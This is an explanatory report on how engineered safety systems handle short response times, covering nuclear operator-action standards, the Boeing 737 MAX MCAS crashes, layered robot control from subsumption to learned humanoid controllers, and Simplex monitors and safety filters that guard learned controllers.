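Nuclear regulators allow for slow human responses by requiring the plant to protect itself at first. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, puts this period at about 30 minutes. During that time, engineered systems should keep the plant within safe limits. Operators may still act, but the safety case should not depend on them to start, adjust or switch off a safety system. Similarly, safety assessments of chemical plants do not count on an operator's response to an alarm when time is short.

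The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets criteria for the minimum response time that a designer must allow for each operator action. If the action is needed sooner, the designer must automate it or redesign the system. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track these times.

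The case for automating early actions rests partly on error rates. In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether to require more automation. Its analysis assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 actions in the stressful period just after a fault and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On these figures, automating an early action makes failure 100 times less likely, compared with 10 times for a later one. The NRC described the uncertainties as very large.

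Even when operators have enough time, the 1984 standard lets them perform a safety action manually only if a single wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The notice also describes a problem with a time estimate at Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey. The plant's procedure for a loss of coolant required more than 10 manual actions to switch the emergency cooling system from a storage tank to recirculated water. In 1996 the plant's owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could finish in time in the hardest case, when one valve failed to close automatically. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis had left out plausible operator errors.

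The fixed times in the standard have a weaker basis than the principle behind them. When NRC staff proposed in 1995 to settle the automation question by endorsing ANSI/ANS-58.8, the agency's advisory committee objected that the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC eventually closed the question without new requirements, citing better training, plant-specific simulators, and symptom-based emergency procedures, which operators can follow before they have diagnosed the fault. Half an hour is best read as a cautious convention that leaves time for confusion and correction, rather than as a measurement of how long operators take.

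### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a hard-coded function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading that was much too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

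Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to move the stabiliser back. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described these assumptions in a 2019 safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Based on them, Boeing classed the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

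The assumption about recognition failed first. In its simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. In the accidents, that fault also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts about unreliable flight readings. The same fault therefore started the unwanted action and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose. For that reason, layer of protection analysis, a method used in process plants, would not count the pilots as an independent safeguard.

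The Lion Air crew moved the stabiliser back more than 20 times. But MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the trim switches, and they never cut the power to the stabiliser motor. A different crew had cut the power on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew also found the right switch and cut power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not regain control. The NTSB and its French counterpart later objected that Ethiopia had said too little in its final report about the crew's performance, which included leaving the engines at take-off thrust.

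American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. They must also practise for the failure in a simulator. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots with all the alerts that a failure would set off.

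MCAS was entirely hard-coded. It followed a rule that people could have examined beforehand, and it did what its designers had specified. The case shows that hard-coding a fast function is not enough to make it safe, though it does not show that a learned controller would have coped better with one bad sensor.

### Whether practice can keep people ready

The 737 MAX pilots were already flying by hand when MCAS acted, but many people who supervise automation only watch it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this makes them worse at taking over. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they cannot automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the machine by hand.

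The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators have the least practice.

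Recent evidence from medicine fits this argument. TinyFish cites a study at four endoscopy centres, where the detection rate for adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had worked regularly with AI assistance. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

Driving studies suggest roughly how much drills and better alerts help. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.00 second faster the second time than the first, or about 37% of the 2.72-second average. Drivers who received a request were 0.58 seconds faster than those who had to notice the problem unaided. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though few studies made that comparison.

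These savings are in the time to the first action, and practice may do less to speed up the stages that need thought. Drivers in Zeeb's second experiment took control from the automation four times. Between the first takeover and the last, the average time to look at the road fell from 1.17 to 0.89 seconds, and the average time to reach the wheel fell from 1.74 to 1.54 seconds. The time to intervene showed no learning effect, although the four situations differed too much for a clean comparison.

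Regular handovers might improve the quality of control. Bainbridge suggested giving plant operators a short period of manual control in each shift. In Merat's experiment, drivers watched the road more steadily after the automation switched off on schedule than after it switched off because they were looking away. That comparison is biased towards the schedule, because drivers in the other condition were already inattentive when the automation switched off. Merat and colleagues also doubt that regular switch-offs are practical in a car.

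Drills prepare people only for faults that somebody has thought of and can reproduce. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot rehearse an unknown failure in a simulator. At Salem, the simulator could not reproduce a valve failure that the emergency procedures already covered.

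## Layered robot control, from subsumption to two-speed learned robots

A person who takes over from automation may need several seconds to act, and longer to regain good control. A robot moving through a busy room often has less time than that, so its designers must divide the work among controllers inside the machine. Since the 1980s, roboticists have arranged these controllers in layers. Early designs were hard-coded throughout. Some recent designs use learned controllers even in the fastest layer, so they help test whether short deadlines call for hard-coded control.

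### The trouble with planning first

In the mid-1980s, most designers of mobile robots followed the sense-plan-act approach. Sensors supplied data for a model of the world, a planner used the model to work out a sequence of actions, and an execution system carried them out. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that a designer had to build some version of every stage before the robot could run. A change to one stage could also force changes to its neighbours.

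The approach was also slow. Gat points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the world may change while the robot is planning, so the plan is wrong before the robot starts to follow it. An unexpected result halfway through the plan also leaves the remaining steps unsuited to the situation. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

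### How subsumption works

Brooks proposed a different division, the subsumption architecture, in which each layer produces a complete behaviour. He listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, and at level 1 it wanders without hitting anything. At level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes. At level 7 it would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. Brooks had completed levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

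The engineer builds level 0 first, debugs it thoroughly and then never alters it. Level 1 goes on top and can read data inside level 0 or replace some of that data. Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks wrote. The modules send each other messages over "wires" and have no shared memory or central controller. Each input holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

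A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In inhibition, a signal blocks a module's output for a fixed time. In suppression, a signal blocks a module's usual input messages for a fixed time and takes their place. The designer chooses these times. Brooks's sample code sets one of them to 20.0, without giving a unit.

### One obstacle, three responses

Suppose a person walks towards a robot running only level 0. Twelve sonar sensors measure distances, and a module turns the readings into a map centred on the robot. Another module, Feelforce, treats each detected point as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so a point 1 metre away pushes four times as hard as one 2 metres away. When the total force becomes significant, the Runaway module sends a command to the Turn module, which rotates the robot and then passes the command to the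 Forward module to drive it away. Two people could herd the robot through a doorway by walking towards it.

Level 1 makes the robot go around the person instead of fleeing. The Wander module picks a new heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module combines that heading with the push from the obstacles, which usually keeps the robot moving in roughly the intended direction as it passes the person. Avoid sends its command to Turn and suppresses the one from Runaway.

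If the person then steps in front of the moving robot, neither Avoid nor Runaway can change its course, because Turn ignores new commands until the movement ends. Instead, the Collide module checks the map for objects dead ahead and sends a halt signal directly to Forward, which stops the robot. Turn then accepts commands again, and Avoid can steer another way.

Brooks reports that the robot hit nothing in several hours of operation, but adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". He accepted that a fast enough object could still cause a collision. All three modules also depend on the same sonar map, so an engineer analysing a process plant would not count them as independent protection layers. Gat notes that a smooth surface can reflect a sonar pulse away from the sensor, so the obstacle goes undetected. One missed reading could prevent all three modules from responding.

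### When a higher layer is late

In subsumption, a higher layer can suppress a lower one only by sending replacement data. If the planner is slow and no new data arrive, the suppression expires and the lower layer's commands get through again. The robot then behaves less cleverly, but it doesn't stand still waiting for a plan.

How well this works depends on the time constant. In the worst case, the higher layer sends one last command just before it fails, and the lower layer has to wait for the whole constant to run out. Brooks does not state a limit, but one follows from the design:

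time constant + lower layer's response time < time available

If the constant were 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second could come 3 metres closer before Runaway could move the robot. Meanwhile, Collide could still stop the robot from driving into the person, but it could not move a stationary robot out of the way.

The expiry protects against a higher layer that sends its commands late, but a faulty module that keeps sending wrong commands on time keeps its authority. Brooks reduced this danger in level 2 by having its route planner send headings to Avoid, with no direct connection to the wheels. The planner can therefore choose a destination while Avoid still steers around obstacles. In both simulated runs that Brooks shows, the planner suppressed the robot's wandering, but the robot still avoided an obstacle on its route.

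### Which layer should win

In subsumption, the higher layer usually overrides the lower one, as Avoid does with Runaway. A safety interlock instead lets a simpler system take control in an emergency, as when a pressure trip overrides the more capable system that runs the plant.

Brooks had good reason to let the higher layer override runaway, which responds to nearby objects regardless of the robot's destination. If runaway always took priority, the robot would have difficulty reaching a place beyond two closely spaced obstacles, but Brooks's robot could squeeze between them. The higher layer has more information about the task, so it can determine when coming close to something is worthwhile.

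However, Brooks describes no wire that lets a higher layer suppress the collide module's halt signal, so this part of the robot works much like an interlock. His design therefore lets lower layers override higher ones as well as the reverse, although the name "subsumption" refers only to higher layers overriding lower ones.

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tested the architecture in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991) and objected to its general rule that higher layers override lower ones. Gat quotes their conclusion: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." They also found that deciding which of two behaviours was higher could be completely artificial. Their main complaint was that higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers separately. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour could mean redesigning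 the whole controller.

That complaint also weakens the case for testing level 0 once and leaving it alone. The tests cover level 0 by itself, but in the finished robot other modules replace some of its data. To rely on the original tests, an engineer would need at least one path that no higher layer could interfere with. Collide's halt signal seems to be such a path.

In later robots, higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. One of these was Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989 that searched for foam coffee cups and carried them to a light. Gat reports that Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing. There is no record that Herbert, a subsumption robot built to fetch soda cans, ever completed its task flawlessly. But Herbert had a harder job and a more complicated vision system, as Gat acknowledges,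 so the difference in reliability may not be due to the control method alone.

Hartley and Pipitone seem right that no single direction of override suits every decision. Runaway is a preference for open space, so a better-informed layer can reasonably override it. Collide enforces a limit, and a higher layer able to override it would remove the protection just when that layer's own mistake had made it necessary.

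### Gat's three layers

Around 1991, at least three research groups arrived at similar designs with three layers. Gat calls these the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

| Layer | Task | Information it keeps | Limit on computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Links sensors to motors through feedback loops | As little as possible, and only briefly | A fixed bound, short enough for stable control |
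| Sequencer | Chooses which behaviour the controller runs | Memories of the past | Short compared with changes in the environment |
| Deliberator | Plans and searches | Predictions about the future | None |

The controller has the strictest rules. Each cycle must finish within a fixed time, whatever the sensor readings. Its programs should also detect their own failures so that another layer can correct them. Gat considered this more realistic than writing programs that never fail. The sequencer should normally avoid searching through possible plans, because a search can take too long. The deliberator may take so long that the robot changes behaviour several times before it produces an answer.

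Gat's reason for having three layers is in the column on information. A prediction or memory can become false as the world changes, and a robot that acts on it may then do the wrong thing. A controller that keeps little information has little that can go out of date. Calculation speed matters in this account because the world can change more during a slow calculation.

Gat measures "fast" and "slow" against the rate at which the environment changes, so a one-second calculation might be fast in an empty warehouse and slow in a crowded corridor. Gat also concedes that if the environment changed slowly enough, or a planner were fast enough, the controller could contain the planner. The design would then be essentially sense-plan-act again. Gat kept planning out of the controller because no planner of the 1990s was fast enough for realistic environments, a limit that faster computers could remove.

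### Alfred's collisions

Gat's robot Alfred shows how designers applied these rules. Alfred was a cylinder 12 inches across with twelve sonars. Its controller ran on a small onboard computer, and the other two layers ran on a laptop on top. In a 1993 robot contest, it came second in escaping from a furnished office and was the only robot to finish another event, finding a coffeepot in a maze. One person wrote all the contest code in three days.

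A safety routine ran constantly in Alfred's controller. It slowed the robot when an obstacle appeared and stopped it when one was very close. A single reading of an obstacle was enough to slow Alfred down, but the robot needed a series of clear readings to speed up again. This made it cautious in cluttered spaces, where some sonar pulses would miss the obstacles. The safety routine could stop the robot whatever behaviour the sequencer chose, so here the lower level could override the higher one.

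Alfred detected a collision by a change in its motor current. By the time the current changed, mechanical stress had already built up in the drive. Stopping would have preserved the stress, because the motor controller would have tried to hold the wheels still, so the robot had to back up to relieve it. Gat put this response in the controller so that it would happen as quickly as possible, although he thought it belonged in the sequencer because the controller had to remember the collision for a few seconds.

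Gat moved another decision up a layer because the controller lacked information. If an obstacle was on one side, the controller turned Alfred the other way. If the obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so it left the choice to the sequencer. A faster controller would have been no better at making that choice. Where a decision belongs therefore depends on more than the time available, even in an architecture that people usually describe in terms of speed.

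### Robots with two learned speeds

People wrote the rules in every layer of Brooks's and Gat's robots. Many recent robots keep the division between slow and fast control but use learned models for both. The slow part is often a vision-language model, like those that supply hints in Waymo's cars, and the fast part turns that model's output into movement.

*Helix*, published by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes one such pair. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It runs 7 to 9 times a second and interprets the scene and the instruction. System 1 has 80 million parameters, runs 200 times a second, and controls the robot's upper body, including individual fingers.

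System 2 sends System 1 a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the current goal. System 1 combines the latest vector with new camera images and never waits for System 2 to finish, so it issues 22 to 29 commands for each goal update. During training, Figure adds a delay between the two models' inputs to match the delay on the real robot, so System 1 learns to work with a goal that is slightly out of date.

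This delay matters when only System 2 can recognise a change. Suppose System 2 runs 7 times a second and each calculation takes the full 143 milliseconds between runs. If an event happens just after System 2 takes in an image, the event won't appear until the next image 143 milliseconds later, and the result will take another 143 milliseconds. System 1 may act on the old goal for almost 0.3 seconds, although it can still adjust to movements it can interpret without System 2.

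In Helix, as in subsumption, the fast layer keeps working when the slow one is late. In Brooks's robot, suppression then expires and the lower layer returns to its own behaviour. Figure describes no such expiry for the goal in Helix, so if System 2 stopped updating, System 1 would presumably keep pursuing the last goal it received. A designer could easily add a time limit to the goal, but would also have to decide what the robot should do when the limit passed.

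Authority is also harder to trace in Helix. In Brooks's design, anyone can see from the wiring that Avoid overrides Runaway. Helix's System 2 cannot move a joint directly, so the vector it sends to System 1 is formally closer to advice than to a command, but System 1 learns in training how to respond to it. Figure trains both models together, so the vector's meaning also comes from training. If the goal and the latest camera image call for different movements, no written rule determines which one prevails.

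### A learned layer at 1,000 commands a second

In Helix, the layer that ran 200 times a second still depended on other software to control the whole body. The 2026 version replaced much of that software. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new bottom layer, System 0, which sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second to handle balance, contact and coordination. This 10-million-parameter network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

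Figure made the change mainly to coordinate the whole body with one learned system, rather than to gain speed. Conventional humanoids use separate controllers for walking and handling objects, and a state machine switches between them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches and then walks again. Figure considers these switches slow and brittle, because lifting an object changes a robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions without human help.

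NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released on 9 November 2026, divides control in a similar way but at different speeds. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) describes it as a "world action model", which predicts both the robot's next movements and how they will change the scene. A separate reasoning model plans the task and checks progress, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements and recovers from problems. On the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 易's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) reports that GR00T 2's faster "Turbo" version takes about 124 milliseconds per action prediction.

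The same article reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds each time it ran. The table lists these times alongside Figure's published rates.

| System | Component | Time per update or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | System 2, goals and language | 111–143 ms |
| Helix and Helix 02 | System 1, movement | 5 ms |
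| Helix 02 | System 0, balance and coordination | 1 ms |
| GR00T 2 Turbo | Action model | About 124 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose model | 18.56 s |

The action model in GR00T 2 is the faster part of its pair, yet one prediction takes about as long as an update of Helix's slow System 2. "Fast" and "slow" thus describe a component's place in a particular robot, much as Gat said. GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. It could still control a robot well, in a way close to the old sense-plan-act approach, if the objects on a table stayed where they were during that time, but it could not catch one that started to fall.

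These figures leave out some of the delay between an event and the robot's response. A layer that sends a command every 5 milliseconds may be using an image older than that, and the motors need time to move the arm. An engineer would have to measure the whole chain from event to movement, as with the sensor, logic and valve in a process plant. A robot with slow predictions can still move smoothly if each prediction covers several steps, but it cannot take account of a surprise until the next prediction.

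Even so, Helix 02 is strong evidence that learned control can be fast enough for short deadlines. Its most frequent commands come from System 0, a neural network small enough to issue one every millisecond. The case for a hard-coded controller at that rate has to rest on verification rather than speed.

### What success rates leave out

The published results mostly measure whether a robot finishes its task. Figure announced the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, with the rest of the setup unchanged. Figure tested the robot on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. 易 reports that in longer assembly tests, GR00T 2 completed each of three toys 97 or 98 times out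 of 100.

A failed towel fold usually harms nobody, so a 44% failure rate is weak evidence of how dangerous the robot is. A high success rate is also weak evidence, because a robot may finish the job after hitting someone on the way. To give a learned layer the final authority over a hazard, engineers would need to know how often it fails dangerously. A hundred trials are too few to show that this rate is low enough, because a robot that failed dangerously 3 times in 100 on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing them all without such a failure.

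Developers nevertheless advertise improvements in safety. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest robot model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Figure says System 0 ensures that the robot carries out every movement safely and stably. The dishwasher demonstration supports the claim that the system can coordinate a long task, but it's weak evidence that every movement is safe and stable.

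### What remains hard-coded

Figure's descriptions of Helix and Helix 02 mention no fixed limits on force, speed or distance from people, though the robots may well have them. Motor drives, for instance, commonly limit current and temperature, though mainly to protect the motor. Figure does describe a fixed structure around the learned models. People chose how often each layer runs, what information it receives and which layer it can send commands to. In the original Helix, the model even decides when a task is finished, by estimating the percentage completed.

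A layer's inputs limit what it can protect against. System 0 receives the positions and movements of the robot's own body, but no camera images. It may be able to keep the robot upright after a push, but it cannot detect a child in the robot's path. Detecting the child is left to System 1, System 2, or a separate protective stop that halts the robot before it reaches a person.

Choosing a safe state is also harder for a humanoid. A wheeled robot like Brooks's can stop and stay where it is, but a standing humanoid may fall if its motors lose power. It has to keep balancing as it stops, and in Helix 02 the balance controller, System 0, is learned. A hard-coded stop might therefore have to block forward motion while leaving System 0 in charge of the joints. The alternative is a verified fallback controller that can balance the robot by itself, which would have to do part of the job that Figure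 moved from 109,504 lines of code to a neural network.

Learned models may also start to write the fixed rules. Writing for NVIDIA, Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that robotics researchers are using advanced AI agents to create interpretable code for physical robots. Such code could run without the agent and need not change with experience, so it would behave like hard-coded control even though no person wrote it. The agent could take minutes or hours to write a rule that the robot then applies in milliseconds, and engineers could inspect and test the code before the robot uses it.

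## Switching from a learned controller to a verified one

Engineers may be unable to verify a neural network that drives a car or balances a robot, but they can still give it authority if they verify whatever takes over when it goes wrong. The Simplex architecture is a well-known design for doing this. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

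A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, here a learned one, normally runs the machine. A fallback controller is simpler and usually less capable, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A runtime monitor switches control between them. The proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so it still holds if the learned controller is badly trained or replaced.

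The same idea works for sorting a list. A computer can run a fast, untested sorting program and check whether the result has the same items in the right order. If it doesn't, the computer runs a slow program that people have proved correct. The user always gets a correct list, but waits longer when the fast program fails. A moving machine is harder to protect because it cannot discard a bad result and start again, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent the harm.

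### The recoverable region

The states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe form its recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it exactly. Let f(s, u) be the machine's next state if it receives command u in state s, and let b(s) be the command that the fallback would give. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets these conditions:

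no state in R is unsafe

if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R

If the fallback takes over while the machine is in R, each of the fallback's commands keeps the machine in R, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For a vehicle whose fallback simply brakes as hard as it can, a state is recoverable if

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) < distance to the nearest obstacle

The left side is the braking distance. A car that is 8 metres from a wall and needs 10 metres to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already outside R. A fallback that could also steer around the wall would have a larger recoverable region, so the learned controller could keep authority for longer.

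### When the monitor must take over

Suppose the monitor checks the machine every T seconds, and each decision needs another D seconds to reach the actuator and take effect. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge now, its next decision cannot take effect until T + D seconds from now. The learned controller may therefore keep authority only if

every state the machine could reach within T + D seconds is in R

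If a check fails, the monitor must switch to the fallback. The switch takes effect D seconds later, and the machine is still in R then because the previous check covered that interval. The rule requires a limit on how far the machine can move or how much its speed can change in that time, but no assumption about how the learned controller works.

Phan and colleagues use a less cautious version, in which the monitor predicts what the learned controller's proposed command will do over the next time step. The monitor can simulate that step or, if the machine's behaviour is uncertain, calculate all the states the machine might reach. A method that needs less computation is to shrink R in advance by the most the state could change in one step, and then check only whether the machine is inside the smaller region.

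Consider a vehicle that travels at 10 metres a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and actuator delays, T + D, add up to 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels another 3 metres before it starts to brake, so the monitor must act at least 13 metres from an obstacle. With delays of 1.2 seconds the extra distance is 12 metres and the monitor must act at 22. In general,

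distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This formula assumes that the vehicle holds a constant speed until the brakes act. A faulty learned controller might accelerate instead, which would increase both the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance. The table compares constant speed with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

| Delay | Distance needed at constant speed | Distance needed if the vehicle accelerates |
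|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 10 m |
| 0.3 s | 13 m | 15.0 m |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 32.7 m |

A slow monitor can be as safe as a fast one if it takes over earlier, but the learned controller can then operate in fewer situations. In a street where something is usually within 22 metres, the vehicle with the slower monitor would spend most of its time under the fallback unless it drove more slowly. With 13 metres of clear road, it could travel at only 6.9 metres a second.

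The formula must use the worst-case delay, which is difficult to establish for modern computers. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches and other hardware features make a program's running time vary widely, with rare but very long delays. A designer who allows for the longest conceivable delay may have to take control from the learned controller far too early. Xu and colleagues argue for calculating how far a missed deadline would push the machine off course, because a deadline missed during a sharp manoeuvre can matter much more than one missed in steady motion.

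### Filters that correct a command

Instead of replacing the learned controller, a safety filter changes its commands as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is zero or positive in the states that the filter must protect and negative outside them. The filter allows a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the margin does, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. If the proposed command breaks the condition, the filter finds the closest command that meets it.

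For the vehicle in the example, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. With no delays and α set to 1 per second, the filter starts to restrict the car long before it would have to brake fully. At a speed of 10 metres per second, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 20 metres from the obstacle. At the same speed, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more at 16 metres, and at the full 5 at 10 metres. A Simplex monitor with no delay would not intervene until 10 metres, and would then apply the brakes fully. The filter gives a smoother ride than the switch but restricts the learned controller sooner.

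A filter usually needs more computation and can be harder to build. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. For some machines this problem has a form that a computer can solve quickly, but for others it is hard to guarantee an answer before the deadline. There may also be no command that satisfies every constraint. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited actuators remains an open problem.

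Some designers blend the two controllers by averaging their commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average command could lead straight into the post.

Training a learned controller behind a filter can also make it dependent on the filter. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train neural networks to balance a simulated pole. In one, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unrecoverable command, with a large penalty. They then ran each network without correction from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties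 never did. The filter had kept unrecoverable commands out of the first group's training data, so those networks had no chance to learn that the commands were bad.

### Giving authority back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stays off after a switch until a person turns it back on. This is safe, but a rover that brakes once for an obstacle would never finish its journey by itself. If the monitor instead gave control back as soon as the machine was inside R again, the learned controller might push it straight out, causing chattering, in which control flips rapidly back and forth. A filter can also chatter when small changes near the boundary turn its constraint on and off. The resulting jerky commands wear out the actuators.

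The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning authority than for withdrawing it. Phan and colleagues simulate a rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres a second that brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. The fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres, which is the sum of the stopping distance, a safety distance of 0.2 metres and an allowance of 0.01 metres for gaps between the rover's sensors. The learned controller regains authority only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can travel in five time steps, so the learned controller cannot lose authority again immediately.

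Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge. The neural network continues to propose commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation shows what each would have done, and the training penalises the unrecoverable ones. In 10,000 runs of the simulated rover, the fallback took over in 456, which gave about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

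Eight unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs would still be far too many for a controller with no monitor or fallback. With retraining, the fallback takes over less often, but safety still depends on the monitor and the fallback, which do not change. The guarantee also assumes that the monitor has complete information about the machine's state and an accurate model of how the machine moves.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The controller cannot take a dose back, and the fallback can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to block a dose if blood sugar could later fall below the safe range even with the pump off. Blood sugar changes much more slowly than a car's position, but the decision is just as urgent once the pump is about to deliver the dose. The check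 is hard-coded here because a dose is irreversible, not because a learned controller would be too slow.

### Tests on physical machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the design on a pendulum that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. A small neural network ran under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict. The monitor and a conventional fallback controller ran on the same chip, in an isolated part with a real-time operating system. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index of instability that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1.

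When the experimenters pushed the pendulum, the network brought it close to falling. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and returned authority to the network. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time, so a late command could trigger a switch to the fallback even if the pendulum was still stable. The timing margin was small, since the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds and the deadline was 4 milliseconds.

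The proof requires a monitor to predict the next state, but the pendulum's monitor checked only the current one because timing was tight and the estimated region was much smaller than the real one. Nesti and colleagues report that this never caused a failure in their experiments, but they advise designers to account for the omission.

Their other machine was a rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long. The journal version, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), describes three safety zones based on distances measured by a lidar, a laser sensor. The fallback limits the rover to 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 in the middle zone, and stops it in the inner zone. A person has to acknowledge a stop before the neural network can drive again. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover,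 the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The zones reduced the excess speed, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a stop.

Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor and the braking distance was hard to predict. The isolation protects the monitor from an attack on the Linux side, but the monitor and the neural network used the same lidar, so both would receive wrong data if it missed an obstacle.

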